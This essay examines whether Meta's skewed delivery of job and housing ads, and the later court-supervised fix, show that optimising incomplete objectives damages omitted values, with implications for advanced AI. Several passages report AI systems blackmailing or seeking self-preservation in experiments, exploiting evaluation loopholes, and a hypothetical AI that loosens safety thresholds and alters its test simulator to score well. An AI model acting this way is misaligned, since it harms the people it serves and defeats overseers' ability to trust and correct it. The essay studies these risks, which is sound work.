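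Steel calls this comparative process tracing, and proposes it as a way out of the "extrapolator's circle". To know that an animal is a good model for humans, researchers seem to need to know already how a substance affects humans, which would make the animal unnecessary. They can avoid this by comparing only the stages at which the animal and humans are most likely to differ in ways that matter.

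For S, the process would run roughly as follows. Developers choose a measurable objective, the objective omits something, the system scores higher by sacrificing what was omitted, people notice and complain, and the developers fail to fix the problem. Researchers can already examine some of these stages in today's general-purpose models, which serve the same purpose here as human cells do in the laboratory. The third and last stages are the most likely to differ, because a more capable system may recognise the omitted value and may be easier or harder to correct.

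The method may not work well here. Khosrowi argues in *Extrapolation of causal effects* that it is unlikely to help in typical economic and policy applications. This matters here because two of the five stages are about how people and companies behave. Trott notes that mechanisms are harder to identify in the social sciences and that the systems under study may be less stable. Biologists can also take samples from humans, but nobody can examine an AI system of 2035 because it doesn't exist yet.

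### Selected cases and repeated cases

*A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* describes someone who catches a hundred fish, all longer than six inches. This suggests that the pond has no small fish, unless the net cannot catch them. Well-known cases of algorithmic discrimination are selected in a similar way, because journalists and auditors look for failures and seldom write about an advertisement that reached everybody equally.

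How failures are selected can greatly change how much they should shift belief in S. Suppose there are 1,000 platforms, of which 950 fail if S is true and 500 fail if it is false. A campaigner who sets out to publish ten failures will easily find them either way, so the ten published cases should not change anyone's belief in S. If the campaigner had instead picked ten platforms at random and all ten had failed, the same list would give a likelihood ratio of 1.9 to the tenth power, which is over 600. Kotzen reports in *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments* that most philosophers agree we should account for how evidence was gathered, though they disagree about how.

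The Facebook audits are better than a campaigner's list in one respect, because the auditors also published results that did not fit the pattern, such as the pair of colleges with no significant difference. Publishing such results protects against selection within a study, but the choice of what to study was still selective, because the auditors went to Facebook suspecting a problem there.

They also kept going back to the same company. The likelihood ratios of independent observations multiply, so five with a ratio of 1.9 each would raise belief in S from 50% to 96%. But once one audit has found skew in Facebook's software, the next will probably find it too, whether or not S is true. If the probability of a second positive result is 0.95 with S and 0.9 without it, the second audit raises belief only from about 66% to 67%. Repeated audits do make it much more certain that this one company's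 delivery is skewed.

Philosophers call the general principle the variety-of-evidence thesis. Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, state it as the claim that, other things being equal, independent lines of investigation confirm a hypothesis more than replications of similar studies. They add that it sometimes fails. For example, an instrument that gave random answers would be unlikely to agree with itself repeatedly, so repeated agreement is a reason to trust it. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, restores the thesis for sources that are systematically biased instead of random, but finds that even then more independence does not always mean stronger confirmation. The worry about Facebook is closer to systematic bias. If its business makes it unusually prone to skew, a hundred audits of Facebook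 will all reflect that, and one audit of a different kind of company would be more informative.

### When better evidence arrives

Evidence from one system matters less once evidence from a more closely related system is available. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that evidence of AI systems undermining human control has accumulated in controlled experiments. The behaviours include blackmail and attempts at self-preservation, which bear directly on G. This evidence has weaknesses, since models can now often detect that they are being tested, and behaviour in an experiment may not carry over to ordinary use. But these weaknesses do not make the advertising cases any more relevant to G, because the likelihood ratio those cases provide for G is still 1.

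The Singapore document describes AI systems finding loopholes in evaluations as a leading concern among the people who design them. A general-purpose model that earns a high score without doing the task is also exploiting an incomplete objective, and it is much more similar to advanced AI than an ad delivery system is. Someone who already knows about such models therefore learns less from Facebook's ad delivery about what happens when a system optimises an incomplete objective.

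However, S is also a claim about developers, that they will fail even after warnings and with money to spend. A laboratory experiment can show how a model exploits a loophole, but not what a company does over several years when closing the loophole would reduce its revenue. For Facebook's advertising, there is a public record of this, including audits since 2019, lawsuits, a settlement and two European rulings.

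## The argument that these cases show how hard values are to specify

The record of Facebook's job advertisements can support an argument about advanced AI that has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The objective of Facebook's delivery software left out something people value, equal access to job advertisements.
2. Optimising that objective produced outcomes that violated the value.
3. The omission persisted despite warnings, money and legal pressure.
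4. Developers will also train advanced AI on incomplete objectives.
5. We should therefore expect similar violations from advanced AI, with higher stakes.

This section gives the detailed case for hypothesis S, that strongly optimising an incomplete objective violates the values it leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) give the mathematical argument in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They call content recommendation perhaps the clearest demonstration of the harm caused when people cannot specify everything they want.

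### An advertiser who asked for neutrality

The first premise requires a case in which someone wanted this software to provide equal access and it did not. Global Witness placed its advertisements as a test, but *Algorithmic Bias?* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2019) describes a campaign for a real advertiser, a small website about careers in science and engineering. The website ran the same advertisement on Facebook in 191 countries and told Facebook to show it to both men and women. The advertisement reached over 20% more men than women.

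The website could not ask for an audience evenly split between men and women, because none of the objectives Facebook offered concerned who saw the ad. Lambrecht and Tucker tried to get an even split by running separate campaigns for men and women, but Facebook automatically refused because US law forbids aiming a job advertisement at one sex. The law was meant to protect women's access to jobs, but here it blocked an attempt to improve that access. In a sense the law has the same flaw as the software's objective, since it restricts targeting, which is only partly correlated with access.

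"Equal access" could mean that equal numbers of men and women see the advertisement, or that equally interested people have the same chance of seeing it. These definitions can conflict, so a sceptic could reply that equal access is too vague to count as something the objective left out. But in this case the software did badly on both definitions. Fewer women than men saw the advertisement, although the women who saw it were more likely to click on it.

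Lambrecht and Tucker also provide evidence for the second premise, that optimisation caused the violation. The gap was no wider in countries where World Bank figures showed that women had less education or paid work, as it should have been if the software had absorbed local prejudice. The higher price of reaching women is a better explanation, since the premium was especially large in the age group where the advertisement's audience was most skewed. Other advertisers may have had good reason to pay more, since at one online retailer, women who clicked on an advertisement were more likely than men to buy something. Men also saw more of the advertisements when Lambrecht and Tucker ran similar campaigns on each of three other platforms, so this evidence does not depend on Facebook alone.

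A regulator who read the code would probably not have foreseen any of this. Lambrecht and Tucker think the regulator would have seen only an attempt to keep advertisers' costs down.

This evidence does not show that the second premise always holds. In *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem*, Carvalho (2022) simulated a toy society whose members either cooperate with their neighbours or cheat them, while a recommender suggests new neighbours. Only people with a cheating neighbour want a new one, so a recommender can increase the demand for its suggestions by introducing people to cheats. Recommenders that maximised this kind of engagement generally, but not always, left the society worse off than recommenders that promoted cooperation.

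### What happens to the things an objective omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ask when an incomplete objective is certain to do harm. In their model, a human cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one means less of another. The human has to act through a machine whose objective includes only some of these attributes. The machine increases that objective as far as it can, and the human never revises it.

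Their example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users' attention and screen space are limited. The designers put revenue and engagement quality in the objective because these are easier to measure than well-being. As the system optimises, the total value of all four attributes rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. The same happens whichever two attributes the designers choose.

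Two attributes are enough to show why. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that people care equally about revenue *r* and well-being *w*, so the total value is *r* + *w*, and that limited attention imposes the constraint

*w* ≤ 20 − *r*² / 4

The system's only objective is revenue. Revenue starts at zero and well-being at 20, and each extra unit of revenue reduces well-being by more than the last.

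| Revenue | Highest possible well-being | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 19 | 21 |
| 4 | 16 | 20 |
| 8 | 4 | 12 |
| 12 | −16 | −4 |
| 20 | −80 | −60 |

A designer who checked the results early, at a revenue of 2, would conclude that the system was doing good. Once revenue passes 4, people are worse off than before the system was switched on, and revenue is still rising. Where the process ends depends on how low well-being can go. If it cannot fall below zero, revenue and the total both end just short of 9. If it can fall to −80, revenue reaches 20 and the total is −60.

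Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove two general results. The first is that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute that its objective omits ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the machine could lower an omitted attribute a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, and score higher. The second, their main theorem, gives two conditions under which the total falls below any given level. Moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns and rising costs, as in the example, tend to satisfy the first condition. The result holds for every method of optimisation, so a better algorithm would not avoid it.

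### Scarcity and correlation

It is less clear that this happened with the job advertisements. In the model, every attribute uses up resources, so the machine always gains by cutting one that its objective omits, but equal access does not always use up resources. In the earlier invented example, an even split lost the employer 10 clicks because men clicked more often. If both sexes had clicked at the same rate and cost the same to reach, favouring men would have gained the employer no extra clicks.

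A learned skew therefore requires both a budget too small to reach everybody and a correlation between sex and clicking. The first condition is the scarcity in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, which does not require the second. The correlation determines which omitted values suffer. Facebook's objective presumably also omits equal access for left-handed people, but left-handedness probably predicts very little about who clicks on a mechanic advertisement, so left-handed people lose little. This weakens the argument somewhat, because one can infer only that an advanced system will damage the omitted things that stand in the way of a higher score, not everything its objective omits. But even a slight correlation can be enough for a strong optimiser, as the example with click rates of 3 and 2.9 in 100 showed.

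The price effect that Lambrecht and Tucker found is closer to the model. When women cost more to reach, a fixed budget buys fewer views if the audience is split evenly between women and men, so more equality means less reach. But the model doesn't capture why women cost more, because it has only one human and one machine, and the higher price came from the bids of many other advertisers.

The possible damage is also limited, because the worst outcome for one advertisement is that no woman sees it. Skewed delivery therefore resembles the result that attributes omitted from an objective fall to their minimum, but it does not support the prediction of unlimited loss.

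### Companies do add values, slowly

The third premise is that the omission persisted. Companies have, however, added several missing values to their recommenders. If they had tried and failed, that would be strong evidence that values are hard to specify. Stray and colleagues (2021) describe a common procedure. Designers notice and name a problem, then find a way to recognise instances of it, usually by paying people to label examples and training a model on the labels. Finally, they adjust the recommender, for instance by including the new measure in training or by moving items up or down the list just before users see them.

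Spotify treated a playlist as fair to musicians if it contained songs by artists at different levels of popularity. Software can check that easily, but a playlist of songs entirely by men could pass. Twitter tried to measure "healthy conversation" through qualities such as variety and receptivity. In 2017 and 2018, Facebook began to include "meaningful social interactions" in several of its recommenders as a proxy for well-being, but when Stray and colleagues wrote, nobody had published evidence of whether users were better off.

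These cases support the claim that values are hard to specify, but they count against the stronger claim that nobody can specify them. Each addition took research, data and a new model, a process that Stray and colleagues say requires months if not years. Each also put another proxy in place of the value. A company could keep making such additions for a long time without covering everything its users care about.

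Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that some values cannot be added in this way at all. She uses "functional misalignment" for a systematic mismatch between the predictable behaviour a system optimises for and the human goals its predictions are supposed to serve. The system works as designed, but clicks and views mostly record quick, emotional reactions, which are easier to predict than considered judgments. The system shows people more of what triggers those reactions, and their responses become its next training data. Lerman thinks this loop can produce polarisation that no one chose when it runs across millions of users.

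If she is right, better predictions do not help, and may make things worse because the system pursues the wrong goal more effectively. Adding a term for diversity of opinion to the objective would not protect it either, because the loop itself causes the loss. Lerman recommends limits on optimisation instead. Her best experimental example is MusicLab, in which participants chose among songs by unknown artists, ranked by earlier downloads. Songs that were popular early on attracted more downloads, and the final ranking had little to do with quality as measured in a control group that could not see others' choices.

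Lerman's account only partly fits the job advertisements. A woman may scroll past a mechanic advertisement and on reflection wish she had read it, in which case her behaviour misrepresents what she wants. But equal access depends on how advertisements are distributed across many people. A system could know every user's considered wishes and still show the advertisement mostly to men, if on reflection more men wanted the job. Someone therefore has to decide that equal access matters and build it into the system, which raises the question of why Facebook did not.

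### Leaving it out paid

These cases may reflect financial incentives rather than difficulty in specifying values, since a company that earns money from clicks has a reason to prefer the audience that clicks more, even if it understands the value at stake. For sex, at least, the value is not hard to state. Facebook users generally tell the company their sex, so it can compare the share of women who see an advertisement with the share of women among those eligible to see it. A US settlement eventually required roughly this calculation. Lambrecht and Tucker suggested in 2019 that platforms could let advertisers choose to distribute an advertisement equally across groups.

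The timing of Facebook's changes also suggests that the company was responding to pressure. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica showed that it could buy housing advertisements that excluded people with certain "ethnic affinities". Ali and colleagues recount that Facebook then banned some of those options and, in a 2019 settlement, agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit advertisements by age or sex. These changes restricted advertisers but did not affect how the company itself chose who saw each advertisement. Meta did not agree to build a system to reduce disparities in who sees housing advertisements until after a further settlement with the US Justice Department in June 2022.

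The legal pressure was weaker than the third premise suggests. The penalty in that settlement was $115,054, the most the housing law then allowed. Ali and colleagues put the yearly revenue of online display advertising at close to $100 billion, so the fine was about a millionth of that. Court supervision and building the new system presumably cost Meta much more than the fine, but for years it could ignore the problem at little expense.

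Meta later voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements. This counts in Meta's favour, although US law forbids discrimination in both areas and the company had already faced lawsuits over them. It did not extend the system to education advertisements, where Imana and colleagues found racial skew in 2024, and European regulators were still finding indirect discrimination in job advertisements in 2025. If the obstacle had been that nobody knew how to express equal access as a number, we would expect it to affect American and Dutch job advertisements alike.

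This objection also affects the formal result. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the human wants every attribute, including those the objective omits. If Meta places no value on equal access, its objective omits nothing it wants, and the theorem does not show a conflict between Meta and its software. The theorem could still apply if we treat society as the human in the model, since society does want equal access. But society did not choose the objective, and its problem was getting Meta to adopt a value that both could already state.

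Defenders of the argument have two good replies. First, companies with something to sell will also build advanced AI. If they leave values out because that is profitable, the conclusion about advanced AI may still be true, though not because values are hard to specify. Second, difficulty and indifference are not fully separate. Specifying a value takes staff, data and time, and a company that cares only slightly will pay only for an easy fix. Equal access for men and women seems fairly easy to state, so its long absence suggests that Meta cared little. But even a company that cared a good deal could leave out a value that was harder to specify.

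### Telling difficulty from indifference

One way to separate difficulty from indifference is to look at values that companies had a commercial reason to include. Companies wanted to remove clickbait, for example, because a recommender that fills its pages with disappointing articles risks losing its users. Yet engineers' simple measures were not enough, and Facebook and others had to train models on clickbait that people had labelled by hand. Indifference does not explain this well, so it is better evidence of difficulty than the job advertisements are. The difficulty was moderate, though, since Stray and colleagues report that the trained models worked better.

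Outsiders can also add the value themselves and measure the trade-offs. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, did this for political hostility. They recruited 9,386 people in the United States to install a browser extension, then randomly assigned them to see Facebook, Reddit and X with either the normal ranking or one of five alternatives for six months around the 2024 election. One alternative promoted posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and another added news from reliable sources with a range of political views.

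Taken together, the five alternatives reduced the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. People spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. If platforms want to maximize time on the site, Facebook would lose slightly from such a change and X would gain. X might still reject it because of the cost of running the models that judge the posts.

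The experiment also contains evidence that it is difficult to make a ranking achieve its designers' goals. The researchers had strong reasons to succeed and chose three of their five rankings through a peer-reviewed competition. They still found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or empathy for political opponents, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The researchers could not change what people saw on their phones, and they expect that a platform could do more. Even so, a motivated team that can choose the ranking may get only a little of what it wants, and this difficulty is separate from a company's failure to try.

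For the job advertisements, the most informative test would change the incentive and leave the technology alone. If an omission disappears when the law penalizes it and returns when the penalty is lifted, the company knew how to include the value and chose not to. The Justice Department announced that court oversight of Meta's housing advertisements would run through 27 June 2026. An audit that compared delivery of the same advertisements before and after that date could show whether Meta kept the correction once oversight ended. If a skew persisted despite large penalties and a sincere effort to remove it, that would suggest the value was hard to specify. Meta's repair fits neither case exactly. It reduced the disparities at advertisers' expense, but Imana and colleagues found a simpler design that reached more people in every group.

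### From an advertising budget to advanced AI

The fourth premise, that advanced AI will have incomplete objectives, is the easiest to accept and to overstate. Facebook's advertisers choose an objective from a short list. Developers of general-purpose models can instead train on large numbers of human judgments, which contain some information about fairness even if nobody writes a rule about it. An objective learned this way may still be incomplete, but far less so than a count of clicks.

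Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that this will not be enough. They study objectives, written by hand or learned from human choices, that judge an AI by the outcomes it brings about. In their example, an AI maintains the software for an electricity grid and scores well when there are few outages and its code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Its score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

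Someone could forbid both tricks once they came to light. Marklund and colleagues' concern is the number of tricks that nobody has thought of. They prove a minimum for how much information about the designer's wishes the objective must contain if a highly capable system is to stay safe. In their simplest case, it is

minimum information = (1 / *a*) × *d*

where *a* is the probability that a capable system could bring about any particular outcome, and *d* is the number of bits that separate the required level of safety from the level that a random outcome would provide. The factor 1/*a* is there because the objective must provide for many possible situations: if one safe outcome turns out to be unattainable, it has to direct the system to another.

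How demanding this requirement is depends on the inputs. Suppose that one outcome in a hundred is safe, the designer wants a safe outcome at least half the time, and *a* is one in a million. Then *d* is about 2.3 bits and the minimum is 2.3 million bits, or roughly 290 kilobytes, about the size of a small photo. Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers for a coding AI, where describing a single outcome might take terabytes and a sufficient plan might have to list millions or billions of outcomes. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real system. The basic theorem assumes that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other, which is plainly untrue of human values. The researchers relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes and argue that the requirement would probably remain very large.

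The result concerns highly capable systems that pursue outcomes, and does not cover systems that designers train to imitate human actions. Under the conditions that Marklund and colleagues set, random or simple behaviour is safe, and a system with the right limits on its capability does better than no system. They acknowledge that most known cases of AI exploiting a flawed objective are benign and that designers can typically fix them by changing the objective. The mechanic advertisement belongs with these milder cases because, although it did harm, the software could only choose who saw an advertisement, and Meta could change how it chose.

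Whether similar omissions would be worse in advanced AI therefore depends on whether people can correct the objective in time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that correction can work if the machine wastes no resources and the human keeps updating the objective to include whatever currently matters most. Each step then makes the human better off until the most important attributes matter equally. In Imbue's podcast interview *Dylan Hadfield-Menell, UC Berkeley/MIT*, Hadfield-Menell explains that such an objective only has to point in a good direction for now, rather than define what people want in the long run, provided that people can update it fast enough.

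The guarantee fails if the machine changes the world faster than people can react, or if it prevents them from changing its objective. Facebook's software did not resist correction, yet about four years passed between Ali and colleagues' 2019 audit and Meta's first change to how it delivered housing advertisements. A company that took four years to correct an advanced AI would be relying on that system to do very little damage in the meantime.

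## What happened when non-discrimination was written into the system

The 2022 settlement of the US Justice Department's lawsuit against Meta required the company to meet a numerical target for equal access to housing advertisements, under a court's supervision. The result tests the specification argument. If values are hard to specify, the target should have left out part of what people wanted, and results on that part should have got worse. Enforcement should have removed the earlier skew without much trouble if the skew only reflected a lack of interest at Meta.

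Meta denied any wrongdoing in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), and no court decided whether skewed delivery had broken the law. The agreement was due to lapse at the end of 2022 unless the two sides agreed on how much the new system had to achieve. They did so in January 2023, after a short extension. According to the department's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, no court had overseen Meta's ad targeting and delivery before.

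### Equal access as a number

The settlement compares the people who could have seen an ad with those who did. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting choices and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past thirty days. Each person counts in proportion to the number of ads they saw in that time. Suppose 100 men and 100 women are eligible, and each man saw 30 ads and each woman 20. The men account for 3,000 of the 5,000 views, so the *eligible ratio* is 60% men to 40% women. If men use Facebook more, the settlement therefore treats a mostly male audience as fair.

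The *delivery ratio* is each group's share of the views that the advertisement itself receives. The gap between the two ratios is called the variance (unrelated to the variance of statistics textbooks), and for sex it is

variance = ½ × (|eligible share of men − delivered share of men| + |eligible share of women − delivered share of women|)

In an example from Imana and colleagues, the eligible audience is half men and half women, but men account for 40% of the advertisement's views and women for 60%. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, so a tenth of the views would have to move from women to men to match the eligible audience. The mechanic advertisement in the United Kingdom, whose audience was 96% men, would have scored 0.46 against an even baseline. For race, the formula adds up the differences for four groups (Black, Hispanic, white and everyone else). Meta doesn't ask users their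 race, so it estimates it from surnames and postcodes.

In a letter to the court, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) set targets that rose in three stages. By the end of 2023, the following shares of housing advertisements had to stay within each limit:

| Limit on variance | Ads with more than 1,000 views | Ads with at least 300 views |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 91.7% | 90.2% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 84.5% | 78.3% |
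| Estimated race, at most 10% | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 61.0% | 56.8% |

Almost a fifth of the larger advertisements could therefore exceed 10% for race by any amount without putting Meta in breach. The consulting firm Guidehouse verified compliance. Meta proposed and paid the firm, and the Justice Department consented to the choice. Imana and colleagues note that Guidehouse worked from totals Meta supplied, ran no test advertisements and received no information about costs.

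### How the software moves views between groups

Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) describes an earlier effort to remove data such as the sex on a user's profile from the models that deliver housing, job and credit ads in the United States and Canada. The company accepted that this might not eliminate differences in who saw the ads, since people's behaviour can reflect past injustice. It therefore built the Variance Reduction System, which corrects a skewed audience whatever the cause, including when one group costs more to reach.

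*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) explains how the system works. The advertisement first runs for a fixed number of views without any correction. The system then counts the viewers in each group, adds random noise to the counts so that nobody can work out an individual's race or sex from them, and compares the result with the eligible ratio. During the next batch of views, a program called the controller decides in each auction whether to raise the advertisement's bid for that viewer. The cycle repeats with a new count after each batch until the campaign ends.

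The controller learned its strategy by trial and error on past data (reinforcement learning). Its reward rises by one for every view from a group that has had too few and falls by one for every view from a group that has had too many. In the 40/60 example, a man's view earns +1 and a woman's −1. The controller receives a numerical summary of what each person has looked at and clicked on, but not their sex or race, and it has learned which summaries go with which result. The original skew came largely from correlations between behaviour and sex or race, and the correction uses the same kind of correlation in the opposite direction. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) remarks that if the system succeeds, the effect is no different from using those traits directly.

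Small campaigns are harder to correct. In Meta's example, the system can adjust after each batch of 15 views, so an advertisement with 15,000 views gets 1,000 chances to adjust and one with 150 views gets only 10. Smaller batches would allow more corrections but reveal more about individual viewers, so the engineers had to trade fairness against privacy.

The reward depends only on the number of views, not on how many different people see the advertisement or what the advertiser pays to reach them.

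### Thirty-six pairs of advertisements

Imana and colleagues carried out the first fully independent test of the system. They ran pairs of identical ads, declaring one in each pair as a housing ad, which switches the system on, and leaving the other undeclared. Meta requires advertisers to declare real housing ads, so the researchers instead used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. Each copy had a $20 budget for 24 hours and an eligible audience built from 30,000 North Carolina voters, balanced by race and sex. With six ads, two traits and three repetitions, they ran 36 pairs.

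The system did what the settlement required. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it, and in 15 of them the system brought it below 5%. The results for sex are less informative because there was little to correct: the variance was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 undeclared copies.

However, the declared copies reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching a thousand people cost 12.02% more. These are largely the same effect, since reaching a tenth fewer people with a fixed budget raises the cost per person by about 11%.

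The comparison has some weaknesses. The two copies went to different lists of voters so that they wouldn't bid against each other, which means they may have competed with different advertisements. The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible ratio and estimated it from the average audience of the declared copies, which makes the system's results look better. As a partial check, Meta had matched more of the white voters than the Black voters to accounts, so the audience it could reach was about 43% Black, close to the researchers' estimate of 42%. Declaring an advertisement as housing may also change which data Meta's models use, so part of the extra cost could come from poorer predictions rather than from the correction.

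### What the number left out

The settlement counts the number of views rather than the number of people who see an advertisement. Imana and colleagues point out that Meta could show an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to a single woman, and the variance from an even baseline would be zero.

The targets also give every advertisement the same weight, whether it has a thousand views or a million. Meta is allowed to leave 19% of the larger housing advertisements above the 10% limit for race, and it could choose the ones with the most views. Imana and colleagues examined a sample of 32,867 political advertisements with 1.3 billion views in total. Exempting the largest 19% would exempt 78.9% of the views, compared with about 19% if the exempted advertisements were chosen at random. They present this as a hypothetical and do not accuse Meta of doing it.

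The third gap is levelling down, which means making groups equal by taking something from the better-off group without giving the other group more. Suppose the eligible ratio is even and each person sees the advertisement once (the numbers are invented):

| | Men who see it | Women who see it | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 600 | 400 | 0.1 |
| 100 views move from men to women | 500 | 500 | 0 |
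| 200 men lose the advertisement | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| Both groups lose | 350 | 350 | 0 |

Moving views to women helps 100 women. Taking the advertisement away from 200 men helps nobody, and in the last row 50 women lose it as well. All three corrections have a variance of zero, so they count equally towards the targets.

Something like the outcome in the last row happened in the tests. The researchers expected the hair-product advertisement to go mostly to Black women without the correction, and they compared its reach in six pairs. In four pairs, fewer people in both groups saw the advertisement when the correction was on. In another, far fewer people in one group saw it, with no comparable gain in the other group.

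This is a mild version of what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model predicts. Reaching more people costs money, and the correction's objective leaves reach out. Reach fell by a tenth, but not to its minimum, partly because the ordinary auction was still optimizing for the advertiser's clicks.

### A cheaper repair

Balancing the audience could itself reduce reach, as in the earlier example where an even split lost the employer 10 clicks. Imana and colleagues therefore tried balancing it another way. They divided the $20 into four $5 campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and compared the combined result with a single $20 campaign under Meta's system.

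They ran 36 such comparisons. In the vast majority, splitting the budget reached more people in every group they examined (Black, white, male and female users), so reaching each person also cost less. They do not propose splitting the budget as a finished solution, since equal budgets do not guarantee equal numbers of views. But the comparisons show that at least part of the lost reach came from Meta's design and not from the aim of a balanced audience.

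Advertisers could not easily split their budgets this way themselves. Few know the race of the people they want to reach, each added trait multiplies the number of campaigns they would need, and Meta does not let housing advertisers target by sex. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could split budgets for them, since it already offers tools that divide a budget automatically.

Budget-splitting would have a drawback that the comparison did not measure. Someone would have to decide who belongs in a separate campaign for Black women, whereas Meta's system uses race only in noisy totals. Meta says it followed outside privacy and civil rights experts in avoiding any estimate of an identifiable individual's race. Imana and colleagues doubt that much privacy is at stake, because the method of estimating race is public and anyone with a person's surname and postcode can apply it. They may be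 right, but a company that sorted its users by race to deliver housing advertisements would also take a legal risk. Budget-splitting is clearly better for reach and cost, but whether it is better overall depends on how much weight one gives to privacy and to treating people without regard to race.

### Rival definitions of fair delivery

Even a perfect match between the eligible and delivered ratios would satisfy only one idea of fairness. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women are eligible for a job advertisement, and that 300 of the men and 100 of the women would want the job. The software predicts fairly well who they are:

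| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| See the advertisement and want the job | 240 | 80 |
| See it and do not want the job | 60 | 20 |
| Total who see it | 300 | 100 |

In one sense this is fair, because 80% of the interested people in each group see the advertisement. The predictions are also equally reliable for both groups, since 80% of the men and 80% of the women who see it are interested. But the audience is three quarters male, which gives a variance of 0.25. To bring the variance to zero with the same 400 views, the software would have to show the advertisement to 200 women, at least half of whom do not want the job.

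The table also shows another inequality. Of the 700 men who do not want the job, 60 (8.6%) see the advertisement anyway, while of the 900 women who do not want it, only 20 (2.2%) do. The software could raise the women's figure to 8.6% by showing the advertisement to 57 more uninterested women, but then only about 51% of the women who saw it would be interested, and the predictions would no longer be equally reliable for men and women.

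Engineering cannot remove this conflict. In 2017, Alexandra Chouldechova proved a limit on imperfect systems that predict whether people have a trait. If the trait is more common in one group than in another, and positive predictions are equally reliable for both, then the groups must differ in how often the system misses people who have the trait, how often it selects people who lack it, or both. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a similar result in 2016 for systems that give each person a probability. They showed that three conditions can all hold only if prediction is perfect or the trait is equally common in both groups: a given probability is equally accurate for both groups, people with the trait receive the same average probability in each group, and people without it do too. In the job example, perfect prediction would end the conflict over errors,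 but the audience would still be three quarters male.

Each definition of fairness in the example can be written as a short formula, but the theorems show that somebody has to choose between definitions that all sound reasonable. Even a company that sincerely wants to be fair has to make this choice. Meta and the Justice Department chose the eligible audience as the baseline, regardless of how interested its members were. Timmaraju and colleagues observe that even this choice can be interpreted in two ways. If the advertiser's targeting picks out the people who qualify, a matching audience gives everyone who qualifies an equal chance. But if the targeting is only a rough guess at who might care, a matching audience balances the groups regardless of qualifications.

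Meta also asks whether a group with little interest in a job should still see ads for it as often as other groups do, when those ads may displace others its members would prefer. Meta has a commercial reason to ask, but the question is reasonable. The obvious reply, which Meta mentions, is that women may show less interest in physics careers because they have had fewer role models, and showing ads according to current interest would help keep that interest low.

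### A hard problem or a reluctant company?

The settlement gives the specification argument some support. The Justice Department and Meta, one of the world's richest technology companies, spent months negotiating a measure of equal access that omitted reach, the number of people who actually see an advertisement. Meta had some reason to protect reach, because it worried that advertisers would move to platforms without such safeguards. Its engineers met the agreed target and reach fell, as one would expect if each repair is another incomplete proxy.

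But the omissions were easy to notice. Imana and colleagues recommend counting people instead of views, setting separate targets for large and small campaigns, and requiring that the total number of views not fall. Each of these rules can be written in one line, so it seems more likely that nobody required Meta's engineers to think of them than that the engineers were unable to. When an ad with a fixed budget reaches fewer people, the advertiser gets less for its money, while Meta still collects the same $20.

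The best evidence about incentives comes from a smaller experiment in the same study. Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, for which the settlement set no targets. Imana and colleagues declared the hair-product ad as housing, employment and credit, with three audiences for each. As a housing ad, it got about 43% to 44% of its views from Black users, close to the estimated baseline of 42%. As a job or credit ad, it got 55% to 60%, and with no declaration, 60% to 65%. The variance for jobs and credit stayed above the 10% limit that applies to housing.

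This comparison comes close to the test suggested in the last section, which would vary the legal penalty while keeping the technology the same. Meta says it uses the same framework in all three areas, but the correction worked well where a court supervised it and hardly at all elsewhere. The comparison used only one advertisement, and Meta may have had a principled reason for the difference, since US law lets employers consider qualifications and lenders consider a borrower's finances. But Meta has not published targets for jobs or credit, so outsiders cannot tell whether it applied a different standard of fairness or a laxer one. On this evidence, Meta's reluctance explains more of the remaining racial skew than technical difficulty does.

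The result also suggests that Meta's earlier removal of sensitive data achieved little. Meta says it removed such data from job, credit and housing advertisements, yet the job and credit advertisements stayed almost as skewed as an undeclared advertisement.

Hypothesis S is the claim that optimising an incomplete objective damages what the objective omits, even when developers have been warned. This case is weaker evidence for it than a failure despite sincere effort would have been. Meta largely achieved the outcomes that were measured under the law. The damage to other outcomes was real but moderate, and outsiders could find it with ordinary advertising accounts and $20 campaigns. Even so, Imana and colleagues didn't present their evaluation until June 2025, more than two years after Meta launched the system in January 2023 and with a year of the settlement left to run.

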